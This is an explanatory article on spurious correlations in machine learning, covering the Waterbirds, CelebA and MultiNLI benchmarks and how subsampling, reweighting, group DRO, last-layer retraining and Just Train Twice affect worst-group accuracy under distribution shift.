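# Subsampling and augmenting training data to reduce spurious correlations, and what this does to behaviour on shifted data

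## Spurious correlations and what it means to extrapolate as intended

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a program trained to recognise cows can score well by detecting grass, then fail on a cow standing on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects many such cases. For example, a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays had learned to tell hospitals apart, partly from a metal token that appears on the scans, and its predictions followed each hospital's pneumonia rate. It did badly on scans from new hospitals. Developers try to prevent such failures by removing training examples that follow the pattern or adding examples that break it.

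### The Waterbirds task

The usual illustration is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made by pasting birds from one photo collection onto backgrounds from another (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The task is to label each picture "waterbird" or "landbird". According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), the waterbirds include puffins, pelicans and mallards, and the backgrounds show either water (ocean and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land.

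In Waterbirds, the bird is the core feature, a property of the input that determines the correct answer both in training and elsewhere. The background is a spurious feature, which predicts the correct answer in the training data but not necessarily elsewhere. A group consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. The correlation holds in the majority groups, which are waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and each training image in them is a counterexample because its background predicts the wrong answer.

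A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), sets those parameters to minimise the average loss over the training set, where the loss measures how far the network's output is from the label. For training examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), the goal is to find the function f that minimises (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). The spurious feature does not appear in this formula, and Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, attribute much of the problem to that: if the background is easier to learn than the bird, minimising the average loss favours the background.

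Developers usually fine-tune a network that has already been trained on a large general dataset, which means they continue training it on their own task. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds. The model classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% on test images, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any single group, was only 60.0%. The same paper set up two similar tasks that also recur in the literature. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. In MultiNLI (often MNLI), the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious feature is the presence of negation words such as "never", which are correlated with contradiction.

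The problem persists in newer and larger models. CLIP and SigLIP 2 are networks trained on huge numbers of captioned web images, and they can label pictures with no further training on the task. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, measured about 51% worst-group accuracy for both on Waterbirds. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 such models. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car, the figure was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.41 for training dataset size. The models differ in many ways at once, but larger models had no advantage on UrbanCars even when only the size of the image network varied.

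### Why the training data leave the rule open

In 95% of the Waterbirds training images, the background matches the bird, with waterbirds shown on water and landbirds on land. A network can therefore classify every training image correctly without recognising birds, by using the background and memorising the exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found this pattern in simulations with models large enough to fit every training point. The models had no training error and did well on new majority examples, where the spurious feature matches the label, but poorly on new minority examples, where it doesn't. Low training loss is therefore no evidence that a network has learned the rule its developer intended.

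Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) state the problem formally in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. They consider the set of all functions whose expected loss on a data distribution p is at most some small number ε. Any two functions in this set give nearly identical predictions on inputs from p, so a developer cannot use held-out data from p to tell which one a model has learned, yet the two may disagree completely on inputs from another distribution. Their example is a dataset with cows only on grass and camels only on sand. A classifier of animals and a classifier of backgrounds both score perfectly on it, and one labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to decide between them. Waterbirds is a slightly milder case because a classifier that uses only the background gets 5% of new images from the same distribution wrong, though this is easy to mistake for ordinary error.

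When several rules fit the training data, which one a network learns depends partly on its inductive bias, the set of assumptions built into its architecture and training procedure. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network could have solved this task using shape, location or the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved. The network was fully connected, meaning that every pixel had its own weights. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights across the whole image, could not have relied on location, so it would have learned a different rule from the same images.

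The data also don't determine which rule is the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues write that this is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the bird pictures as an example: for someone who wants to sort them by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird is the spurious one. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 65 papers and found that few used a causal definition. Researchers called a correlation spurious for four other reasons, all of which could apply to the pneumonia detector: it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, a human would not use it, or using it did harm.

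Deciding which features are spurious takes knowledge of the subject, because a feature's correlation with the label doesn't show whether it determines the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates this with a toy example. Suppose reviewers tend to praise pizza and complain about sushi. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review, although swapping it for "sushi" in any sentence leaves the sentiment unchanged. Now suppose that "was" and "wasn't" occur equally often with good adjectives, and equally often with bad ones. Neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment by itself, yet changing either one reverses it.

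A model extrapolates when it produces outputs for inputs unlike its training data, including combinations of features it never saw. It extrapolates as intended if those outputs follow the rule its developer had in mind. A network that calls every bird over water a waterbird also extrapolates consistently, but it follows a different rule. For systems that act, the corresponding failure is goal misgeneralisation, in which a capable system pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) treats spurious correlations in image classifiers as instances of this failure.

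### Correlation, reliance and behaviour under shift

The correlation is a property of the dataset, and anyone with labels for the background can measure it. Reliance is how much the trained model's output changes when only the spurious feature changes. Behaviour under shift is how the model answers on data where the correlation is weaker, absent or reversed.

A strong correlation between a pattern and a label does not always mean that a model relies on the pattern. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested this with BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained on the same MultiNLI data. For each of ten surface patterns that correlated with a label, another language model edited the pattern out of sample sentence pairs while keeping the logical relation between the two sentences. The study then measured how far the tested model's probability for the associated label dropped. BERT relied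 on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though its presence multiplied the odds of the associated label by about ten. The edits could also change other properties of a sentence, and patterns that occurred together were removed together. If anything, this overstates the reliance on each single pattern, so it does not explain why the models ignored some of them.

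Reducing the correlation in the training data can leave the classifier's rule unchanged, as an invented example shows. Suppose a classifier computes a score from two numbers: b is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and g is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. A positive score means "waterbird". The classifier trains on 1,000 images, 950 of which show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, and learns the score b + 2g. It also stores a correction for each of the 50 counterexamples, which brings the training error to zero but has no effect on new images. The developer then discards 750 of the 950 matching images and trains again. The classifier might learn the same rule and store the same corrections, or it might learn 2b + g.

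| | Original data | Thinned data, same rule | Thinned data, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images whose background matches the bird | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Score on new images | b + 2g | b + 2g | 2b + g |
| New waterbird on water | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| New waterbird on land | −1 (wrong) | −1 (wrong) | +1 (right) |
| Drop in score when land replaces water | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Accuracy if 95% of new backgrounds match | 95% | 95% | 100% |
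| Accuracy if 50% match | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy if 5% match | 5% | 5% | 100% |

Both thinned datasets have the same weaker correlation, and both classifiers fit their training images perfectly, so only their scores on new images distinguish the classifiers. The new rule makes no mistakes in the table, but it still relies on the background half as strongly as the old rule did. If a waterbird is on land and mostly hidden behind leaves, so that b is only 0.4, the score is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which is wrong. A classifier can therefore behave correctly under one shift and still rely considerably on the background.

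### In-distribution, suppressed and reversed tests

The last three rows of the table show three kinds of test. An in-distribution test has the same correlation as the original training data. A suppressed test has no correlation, so with two equally common backgrounds, the background matches the label half the time. A reversed test has the opposite correlation. The standard Waterbirds test set is suppressed, since it splits each type of bird evenly between water and land backgrounds.

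Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, show how much a result can depend on the choice of test. They trained a network to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays selected so that the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis in 95% of cases. They measured AUROC, the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, for which guessing gives 50%. After ordinary training, the network scored 79% both on the dataset's own test set, which does not share the 95% skew, and on a suppressed test, but 46% on a reversed test.

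The suppressed test gave little warning because patient sex hurt the network's predictions about as often as it helped them, and a mediocre detector that ignored sex could also have scored 79%. Relying on sex still lowered the network's accuracy. When Müller and Berens retrained the network and showed it the rare combinations more often, it reached 88% on the suppressed test, a gain of nine points, and 84% on the reversed one. That shortfall could not have been inferred from the first result alone. Breaking a suppressed test down by group, as worst-group accuracy does, recovers some of the information missing from an overall score.

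### Removing examples and adding them

Subsampling means dropping examples, usually from the majority groups, to weaken or remove the correlation. Reweighting keeps every example but gives the minority groups more weight, either in the loss or by drawing them more often, as in the X-ray experiment. Balancing is any subsampling or reweighting that makes the label independent of a named spurious feature. In Waterbirds, making the four groups equal in size would achieve this.

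Augmentation instead adds edited, mixed or generated examples to the training set. An important kind is the counterfactual example, a copy of an existing example with one feature changed and the label updated if necessary. For example, an image of a puffin over the sea could be edited to show the puffin in a bamboo forest, with the label still "waterbird".

Subsampling can only raise the share of counterexamples already in the training set, so it cannot help if every waterbird in the set is over water. Adding examples can introduce combinations that the original data lacked. Zaazou and Thomas trained an image network on cut-out birds over random backgrounds, with an objective that pulled all pictures of the same bird towards one internal representation. They then fitted a simple classifier on a version of Waterbirds with no counterexamples, and worst-group accuracy still exceeded 90%. This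 method requires someone to know in advance that the background is the thing to vary, and to be able to vary it without damaging the image of the bird.

Either way, the developer directly controls the correlation in the data and, with enough labels and effort, can set it to almost any value. It is still unclear when changing the correlation also changes the rule that the trained model applies to new inputs.

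## Subsampling and reweighting when the spurious feature is labelled

A developer who has labels for both the answer and the spurious feature can count the examples in each group and choose each group's share of the training data. Of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 show waterbirds on water, 184 show landbirds on water and only 56 show waterbirds on land.

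### Equal groups and joint balancing

The simplest procedure makes all groups the same size:

1. Sort the training examples into groups by label and spurious feature.
2. Find the smallest group.
3. From every other group, draw that many examples at random, without replacement, and discard the rest.
4. Train in the ordinary way on what remains.

In Waterbirds, subsampling every group to the size of the smallest keeps 4 × 56 = 224 images, less than 5% of the training set. Reweighting keeps all the images and multiplies the loss on each by 1/p, where p is its group's share of the training set. Each waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. Sampling images in proportion to these weights during training has the same effect on average.

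Equal groups change more than the correlation, because waterbirds go from 23% of the data to 50%. Joint balancing removes the correlation but leaves the overall share of each label and each background as it was. If y is the label and z the spurious feature, every example gets the weight

w(y, z) = P(y)P(z) / P(y, z).

The weighted frequency of each combination is then P(y)P(z), so y and z are independent in the weighted data. For waterbirds on land, P(y) is 1,113/4,795, P(z) is 3,554/4,795 and P(y, z) is 56/4,795, which gives a weight of about 14.7.

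| Group | Images | Kept with equal groups | Joint-balancing weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 56 | 0.78 | 2,729 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 56 | 5.18 | 953 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 | 14.73 | 825 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 56 | 0.27 | 288 |
| Total | 4,795 | 224 | | 4,795 |

By weight, 74% of the landbirds and 74% of the waterbirds are now over land. Only 56 photographs show waterbirds on land, so most of what a network learns about waterbirds comes from those 56. A developer can also reach joint balance by subsampling, keeping each image with a probability proportional to its weight, which leaves about 326 images.

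### Why reweighting fails in large models

Reweighting and subsampling to equal groups both make every group contribute equally to the average loss. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa and colleagues found that whether the resulting models are similar depends on their size. For CelebA, they trained a small image network and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed, pretrained network and fitted a logistic regression to between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its outputs.

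With reweighting, the smallest CelebA network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. As the width grew, the training error fell to zero and the worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with only 90 random features, while the lowest among models large enough to fit every training image was 42.4%. Average error, by contrast, fell as models grew. Without reweighting, the worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every size.

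Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. A large model can memorise the examples its rule gets wrong, so reweighting no longer forces it to find a rule that works for the minority groups. They suggest that training tends towards whichever rule leaves fewer examples to memorise.

Their simulation has 3,000 training points, 90% of them in the majority groups. Each point consists of 100 very noisy readings of the label (the core feature) and 100 much cleaner readings of the spurious feature. At these noise levels, averaging the core readings gives the wrong label about 16% of the time, while averaging the spurious readings almost never misidentifies the spurious feature. A model that uses the core feature must therefore store about 480 points, while one that uses the spurious feature must store only the 300 minority points, which favours the spurious feature. Cutting the data to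 equal groups leaves 600 points, including the same 300 minority points. Using the core feature now requires storing about 95 points and using the spurious feature still requires storing 300, which favours the core feature.

In the simulation, the harm from increasing model size depended on both the imbalance between groups and the relative noise of the two features. When the majority and minority groups were equally large, the largest models beat all the smaller ones on the worst group. When the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one, increasing model size did no harm. Replacing the spurious feature's values with pure noise also removed the harm.

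The argument can be made exact for linear models. Logistic regression trained to convergence approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which separates the training data while keeping the nearest points as far from its boundary as possible. This is equivalent to choosing the smallest weights that separate the data by a fixed margin, and each point the model memorizes makes the weights larger. If the model uses the spurious feature, the squared size of the weights is at most a constant plus a term proportional to the number of minority points. If it uses only the core feature, the squared size is at least proportional to the number of *all* points. Sagawa and colleagues proved that a sufficiently large model gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong when there are at least 2,000 majority points for every minority point and the spurious feature is clean enough.

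The same mathematics explains why reweighting has no effect here. The maximum-margin classifier depends only on where the training points lie, so any set of positive weights leads to the same classifier. Informally, once a network fits an example confidently, the loss on it is so close to zero that multiplying it by 62 makes almost no difference. Subsampling can change the boundary because it removes points.

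In the experiments, larger models also did better on both average and worst-group error when trained with subsampling. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model, and almost the same average error (11.1% and 11.3%). The simulation assumes that models rely on the spurious feature because it is less noisy. As Sagawa and colleagues point out, a real network might rely on a background because it is simpler to compute than a bird, and the counting argument does not cover that case.

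### Group DRO and a comparison of seven methods

Reweighting can still work if something stops the model from fitting the training data perfectly. The usual tools are early stopping and a strong penalty on large weights, both forms of regularisation. The paper that introduced Waterbirds used them with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

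minimise over f: max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summing over the n_g examples in group g.

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group and raises the weight of groups with high loss during training. It needs group labels for the training data but not for new inputs.

Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO with standard settings made no difference on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. The network fitted every group almost perfectly, so even the worst group had almost no training loss left to reduce. With early stopping, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.3% on CelebA, 86.0% on Waterbirds and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Early stopping did not help ordinary training, which scored 25.0% on CelebA and 6.7% on Waterbirds when stopped at the same point, because a network that cannot fit every example and is trained to minimise average loss loses accuracy on the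 rare groups first.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, then asked how much group DRO adds to plain balancing. They compared seven methods on CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which the task is to detect toxicity and the spurious feature is any mention of a group such as women, Muslims or black people. Four of the methods balance either the classes (the labels alone) or the groups, by subsampling or by reweighting. The other three are ordinary training, group DRO and Just Train Twice, which trains a first model and then repeats the examples it got wrong. Each method got 50 random combinations of settings per dataset, with five runs of each. (Their table of group sizes has the labels of the Waterbirds groups the wrong way round, so that the 56 waterbirds on land appear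 as landbirds on water.)

The first five columns of figures below give worst-group accuracy when the settings and stopping point were chosen by worst-group accuracy on a validation set (data held out for making such choices). The last column gives the average over the four datasets when the settings and stopping point were chosen by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, no group labels in validation |
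|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
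| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Group DRO has the best average, but its lead over group subsampling comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, a difference well within the noise. Group subsampling was also about seven times faster to train and much less dependent on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weakly regularised models, group subsampling lost 1.5 points, group DRO 10.3 and group reweighting 12. These results show the pattern predicted by the memorisation argument in full-sized image and language networks.

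MultiNLI is unusual because negation words appear in only about 7% of its sentence pairs. Detecting them helps a model with few pairs, so it has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest, which has 1,521 pairs, would keep only 9,126 of the 206,175 training pairs. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that losing so much data cancels the benefit of removing such a mild correlation. They did not test this directly, but group reweighting did no better than subsampling on MultiNLI, even though it discards no data. They suggest that this is because training stopped early for the best reweighted models. By then, a model has seen all the minority examples many times but only part of the majority, much as it would with subsampled data.

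Choosing settings without group labels lowered ordinary training's score by 15.6 points (last column of the table), more than twice the gain from any change of training method. Ordinary training with a group-labelled validation set (73.5%) beat group subsampling without one (68.4%). The way settings were chosen also explains why ordinary training scores 85.5% on Waterbirds here but only 60.0% in the original paper, where the network trained until it fitted every image. A developer who can get only a few group labels should probably use them for validation.

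### When discarding data is the best available choice

*Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2023) proves that under certain conditions no method can do much better than undersampling, even though undersampling can throw away 95% of a dataset.

In their deliberately simple setting, the input is a number between 0 and 1, there are two labels, and the test data come half from the majority group and half from the minority. The data can follow any smooth distribution, meaning that the relevant probabilities cannot change faster than the input does. A method's excess risk is its error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. The minimax excess risk is the lowest excess risk that any method can guarantee across all such distributions.

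In the first case, the minority group is simply the rarer label. Every method then has a worst-case excess risk of at least

(1/600) · n_min^(−1/3),

where n_min is the number of minority examples. The number of majority examples does not appear. To label a point, a learner has to know which class is more common there, and even perfect knowledge of one class leaves the other uncertain. A very simple method achieves the same rate: subsample to equal groups, cut the interval into about n_min^(1/3) bins and predict the more common label in each bin. Subsampling is therefore optimal up to a constant factor. The cube root also means that halving the bound takes eight times as many minority examples.

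In the second case, the groups differ in their inputs but follow the same rule from input to label. The answer now depends on the overlap τ between the two groups' inputs, which is 0 if they have no inputs in common and 1 if their distributions are identical. The lower bound becomes

1 / (200 · [n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ]^(1/3)).

If the overlap τ is much smaller than n_min/n_maj, the majority examples hardly matter and subsampling is again optimal up to a constant. For Waterbirds, n_min/n_maj is 240/4,555, or about 5%. If τ is larger, the majority examples help, and subsampling may waste them.

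Chatterji and colleagues also tried this on photographs of cats and dogs, starting with five times as many cats as dogs. Adding dogs raised a neural network's accuracy by about six points. Adding cats changed accuracy little and sometimes lowered it, even though the training loss corrected for the imbalance.

The theorem is about the worst case over all smooth distributions, but real tasks have more structure. A picture of a duck on a lake contains information about ducks in forests, because the duck looks the same. A method that separated the bird from the background could use the 1,057 waterbirds on water, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Chatterji and colleagues also conclude that a method has to exploit something specific about the shift to beat subsampling. Group DRO's nine-point lead on MultiNLI shows that subsampling can be beaten in practice.

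The minimax result explains why extra majority data may not help, but not why it does harm. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) argue that it does harm because large samples reach further into the tails of a distribution.

For example, suppose there is one input and two classes, each following a bell curve with standard deviation 1. One is centred on −5 and the other on +5, so the best boundary is at 0. A maximum-margin classifier puts its boundary halfway between the two closest points of opposite classes. The most extreme of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.2 from the centre, and the most extreme of 10 draws about 1.5. With 1,000 examples on the left and 10 on the right, the closest points are near −1.8 and +3.5, so the boundary lands at about +0.85, too close to the rare class. With 10 examples on each side,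 the boundary lands at about 0.

If each class instead follows a uniform distribution, with sharp edges and no tails, even a small sample contains points close to the edges. The boundary then stays near 0 with or without subsampling, so discarding data has no benefit. When the groups rather than the classes are unbalanced, the boundary tilts towards the spurious feature instead of shifting sideways, but the tails matter in the same way. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that if the majority groups spread far enough beyond the minority groups, the classifier trained on all the data converges to the one learned without any minority examples.

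The theory applies to linear classifiers that separate the training data perfectly. Chaudhuri and colleagues plotted a trained network's main features on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the features do not look uniform. This is consistent with the explanation but does not show that tails are the main reason subsampling works there. The memorisation argument of Sagawa and colleagues predicts much the same outcome from the number of minority points and the noise in each feature.

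### Retraining only the last layer

If the data is subsampled before training, the whole network learns from a few hundred images. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed a way to avoid this. The network first trains on all the data as usual. The developer then freezes everything except the last layer, which computes the label as a weighted sum of the network's internal features, and fits a new last layer on a balanced subset.

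Chaudhuri and colleagues repeated this with a ResNet50 network. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. Average accuracy rose from 89% to 93% on Waterbirds and fell from 95% to 91% on CelebA. They then compressed the network's 2,048 internal features to the four directions along which they varied most, and got almost the same improvement.

These results came from the same frozen features, so ordinary training must already have produced features that distinguish the birds well. The last layer had put too much weight on the background. The correlation affected how the network used its features more than which features it had. Balancing therefore needs far fewer images, because a few hundred balanced ones may be enough to fit one linear layer even when they are too few to train a network. Retraining only the last layer works only if the network's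 features contain the core feature in a usable form, which is more likely after extensive pretraining on varied images.

### The method of balancing matters in fine-tuning

Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on model size used small networks or fixed features. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more modern pretrained networks to convergence, without early stopping. They balanced classes rather than groups, which requires no labels for the spurious feature. They compared discarding examples from the larger class, sampling the smaller class more often, and giving it more weight in the loss.

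On CelebA and CivilComments, sampling the smaller class more often or giving it more weight improved worst-group accuracy at first. As training continued, accuracy on the worst group collapsed until it was no better than with no balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The rarest group in CelebA, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, so the network trains on the same 1,387 faces repeatedly. Discarding examples from the larger class instead avoided the collapse.

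Discarding examples did harm on Waterbirds because it shrank a group that was already small. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds 3.3 to 1, but only 184 of them are on water, and cutting the landbirds down to 1,113 leaves about 56 of these. In CelebA, the larger class, people who aren't blond, has nearly equal numbers of men and women, so cutting it down does not create a new rare group.

LaBonte and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches. They discarded examples from the larger class until it was, say, two or three times the size of the smaller one, then drew the smaller class more often to make up the difference. Of the methods, this gave the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%). On CelebA, discarding examples until the classes were equal in size remained best, at 74.1%.

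They also found that larger models could do better on the worst group, but only with a suitable balancing method. Gains reached up to 12 points among models that fitted the training data perfectly. With an unsuitable method or none, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as models grew. The earlier finding that size hurts the worst group therefore applies to reweighted or unbalanced training, not to large networks in general. Pretraining also seems to affect whether size hurts.

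### What subsampling costs

Subsampling to equal group sizes discards data, reducing CelebA from 162,770 images to 5,548, and it usually lowers average accuracy. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, the best average error on CelebA was 4.6% with ordinary training on all the images and 11.1% with subsampling. Whether subsampling is worthwhile depends on how common the minority groups will be once the model is in use. If new data have the same correlation as the training data, the model trained on all the data makes fewer mistakes overall.

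A less obvious drawback is that small samples contain correlations of their own. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider an irrelevant yes-or-no feature that each example has with probability one half. All n examples of a rare class share the same value of this feature with probability 2^(1−n), because each example after the first matches it with probability one half. For ten examples that is 1 in 512, so about 20 out of 10,000 independent irrelevant features would be constant by chance, and each would look like a defining feature of the class.

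With 56 examples per group, it is practically impossible for an irrelevant feature to match the label perfectly by chance, but partial correlations are common. The balanced Waterbirds subset has 112 waterbirds and 112 landbirds. The frequency of an irrelevant feature present in half of all images will typically differ between the two by about 7 percentage points, compared with under 2 points in the full training set. Balancing therefore removes one known correlation but makes many unknown ones about four times as large. Each is far weaker than the original correlation between bird and background, but they are unlabelled, so nobody will notice if the network uses them.

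Hackstein and Bender add that surplus majority examples can expose such coincidences. If all ten rare examples happen to have a copyright mark, but so do half of a thousand common ones, the mark can't be what separates the classes. In one experiment, they classified tissue images using 100 positive examples, with the hospital of origin spuriously correlated with the label. Average accuracy over the four groups rose when they added a moderate surplus of negative examples, but fell when negatives outnumbered positives thirty to one. Majority examples therefore reinforce the spurious correlation they follow, but weaken accidental ones. This may partly explain why LaBonte and colleagues got their best results on two datasets by discarding only some of the surplus.

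### Whether groups should be equal

Using equal group sizes is one of many ways to make the label independent of the spurious feature. Suppose a developer keeps all 3,682 landbirds in Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land and three waterbirds on water. About 5% of each kind of bird is then on water, so the background no longer predicts the label. Few people would want this dataset, though, because only 59 of its 3,741 images show waterbirds. Removing the correlation and having enough examples of every group are separate aims, and equal group sizes are a convenient compromise between them. Even making the feature fully independent of the label may not be enough, depending on what caused the correlation.

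Two recent papers question the compromise itself. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fixed the number of fine-tuning examples and varied the share from a given subgroup between 0% and 100%. They tested many attributes, such as age, sex and type of image, across chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. The effect varied widely. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any, but a skin lesion model lost almost ten points on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none of them. Neither the rarity of a subgroup nor the model's initial accuracy on it reliably predicted whether more examples would help.

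What did predict it was how differently the pretrained model represents the subgroups. Alloula and colleagues measured this with the total variation distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose that, among examples with the same label, the distance between the two subgroups' internal representations is at most ε. Now fine-tune the last layer twice, on data that differ only in the subgroups' shares. Alloula and colleagues proved that the accuracy on either subgroup can differ between the two resulting models by at most

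2ε + (the difference in overall accuracy).

If the model hardly distinguishes the subgroups, changing their shares of the training data has little effect. In the experiments, greater separation between subgroups generally went with greater sensitivity to those shares, including when the whole network was fine-tuned, though the bound does not guarantee this. In two large radiology models, balancing by sex or ethnicity had little effect, while balancing by imaging procedure or camera view raised subgroup accuracy by two to three points.

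Most of the attributes in this study were not shortcuts to the label, so the study does not show that Waterbirds would be fine without balancing. An image network presumably represents forests and lakes quite differently, and when it does, their shares of the training data can matter. The result is useful for choosing which attributes are worth balancing when a dataset has dozens of them.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, modelled the core and spurious features as bell curves. For each mix of the four groups they tried, they worked out the best linear classifier and calculated its accuracy averaged equally over the groups. Equal groups gave 92.1%. No mix can beat that in this model, because averaging equally over the groups amounts to testing on balanced data, so a classifier trained on equal groups is tested on the same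 distribution it was trained on. But a tenth of the mixes they tried, some of them heavily skewed, gave at least 91.8%, so accuracy can stay close to the maximum even when the groups are far from equal.

They then trained networks on 343 different mixes for each of four datasets, including variants of Waterbirds and CelebA, and again found many uneven mixes that did as well as equal groups or slightly better. Some of the small advantages could be noise, since the best of 343 results will tend to look good by luck. But because many mixes do about as well as equal groups, anyone who pays to collect data may gain very little from the last few minority examples needed for exact equality.

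Pan and colleagues also used the slope of their accuracy formula to decide which group to add to or cut next. From three uneven starting points, following the slope improved accuracy faster than using the same number of dataset changes to move straight towards equal groups. They chose these starting points because the theory predicted a large difference there. Over much of the range, the two directions roughly agree.

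## Choosing examples when the spurious feature is not labelled

To balance groups, someone has to notice the spurious feature and label it in every training example. In CivilComments, that means marking every mention of a demographic group. Several methods avoid this work by inferring the groups from how a network behaves during training. They depend on simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple features, such as backgrounds, before complex ones, such as birds. Early in training, when a network has learned little except the background, its outputs indicate which images have the usual background for their label.

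### Errors of a briefly trained model

The method in *Just Train Twice* uses only the training examples and their ordinary labels in its two rounds of training:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data).
2. Collect the training examples that this network misclassifies.
3. Train a new network on all the data, repeating each misclassified example a fixed number of times.

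The method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI and from 57.4% to 69.3% on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 to 7.6 points. But in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, the method had almost no advantage over ordinary training.

On Waterbirds, the misclassified examples included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. The published figures imply a set of about 257 images: 49 waterbirds on land, 69 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and a handful of landbirds on land. More than half of the repeated images therefore followed the correlation, probably because waterbirds are the rarer label, which led the first network to misclassify many of them. These images were still useful, since removing the waterbirds on water lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%.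 Replacing each selected image with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups mattered much more than the particular images.

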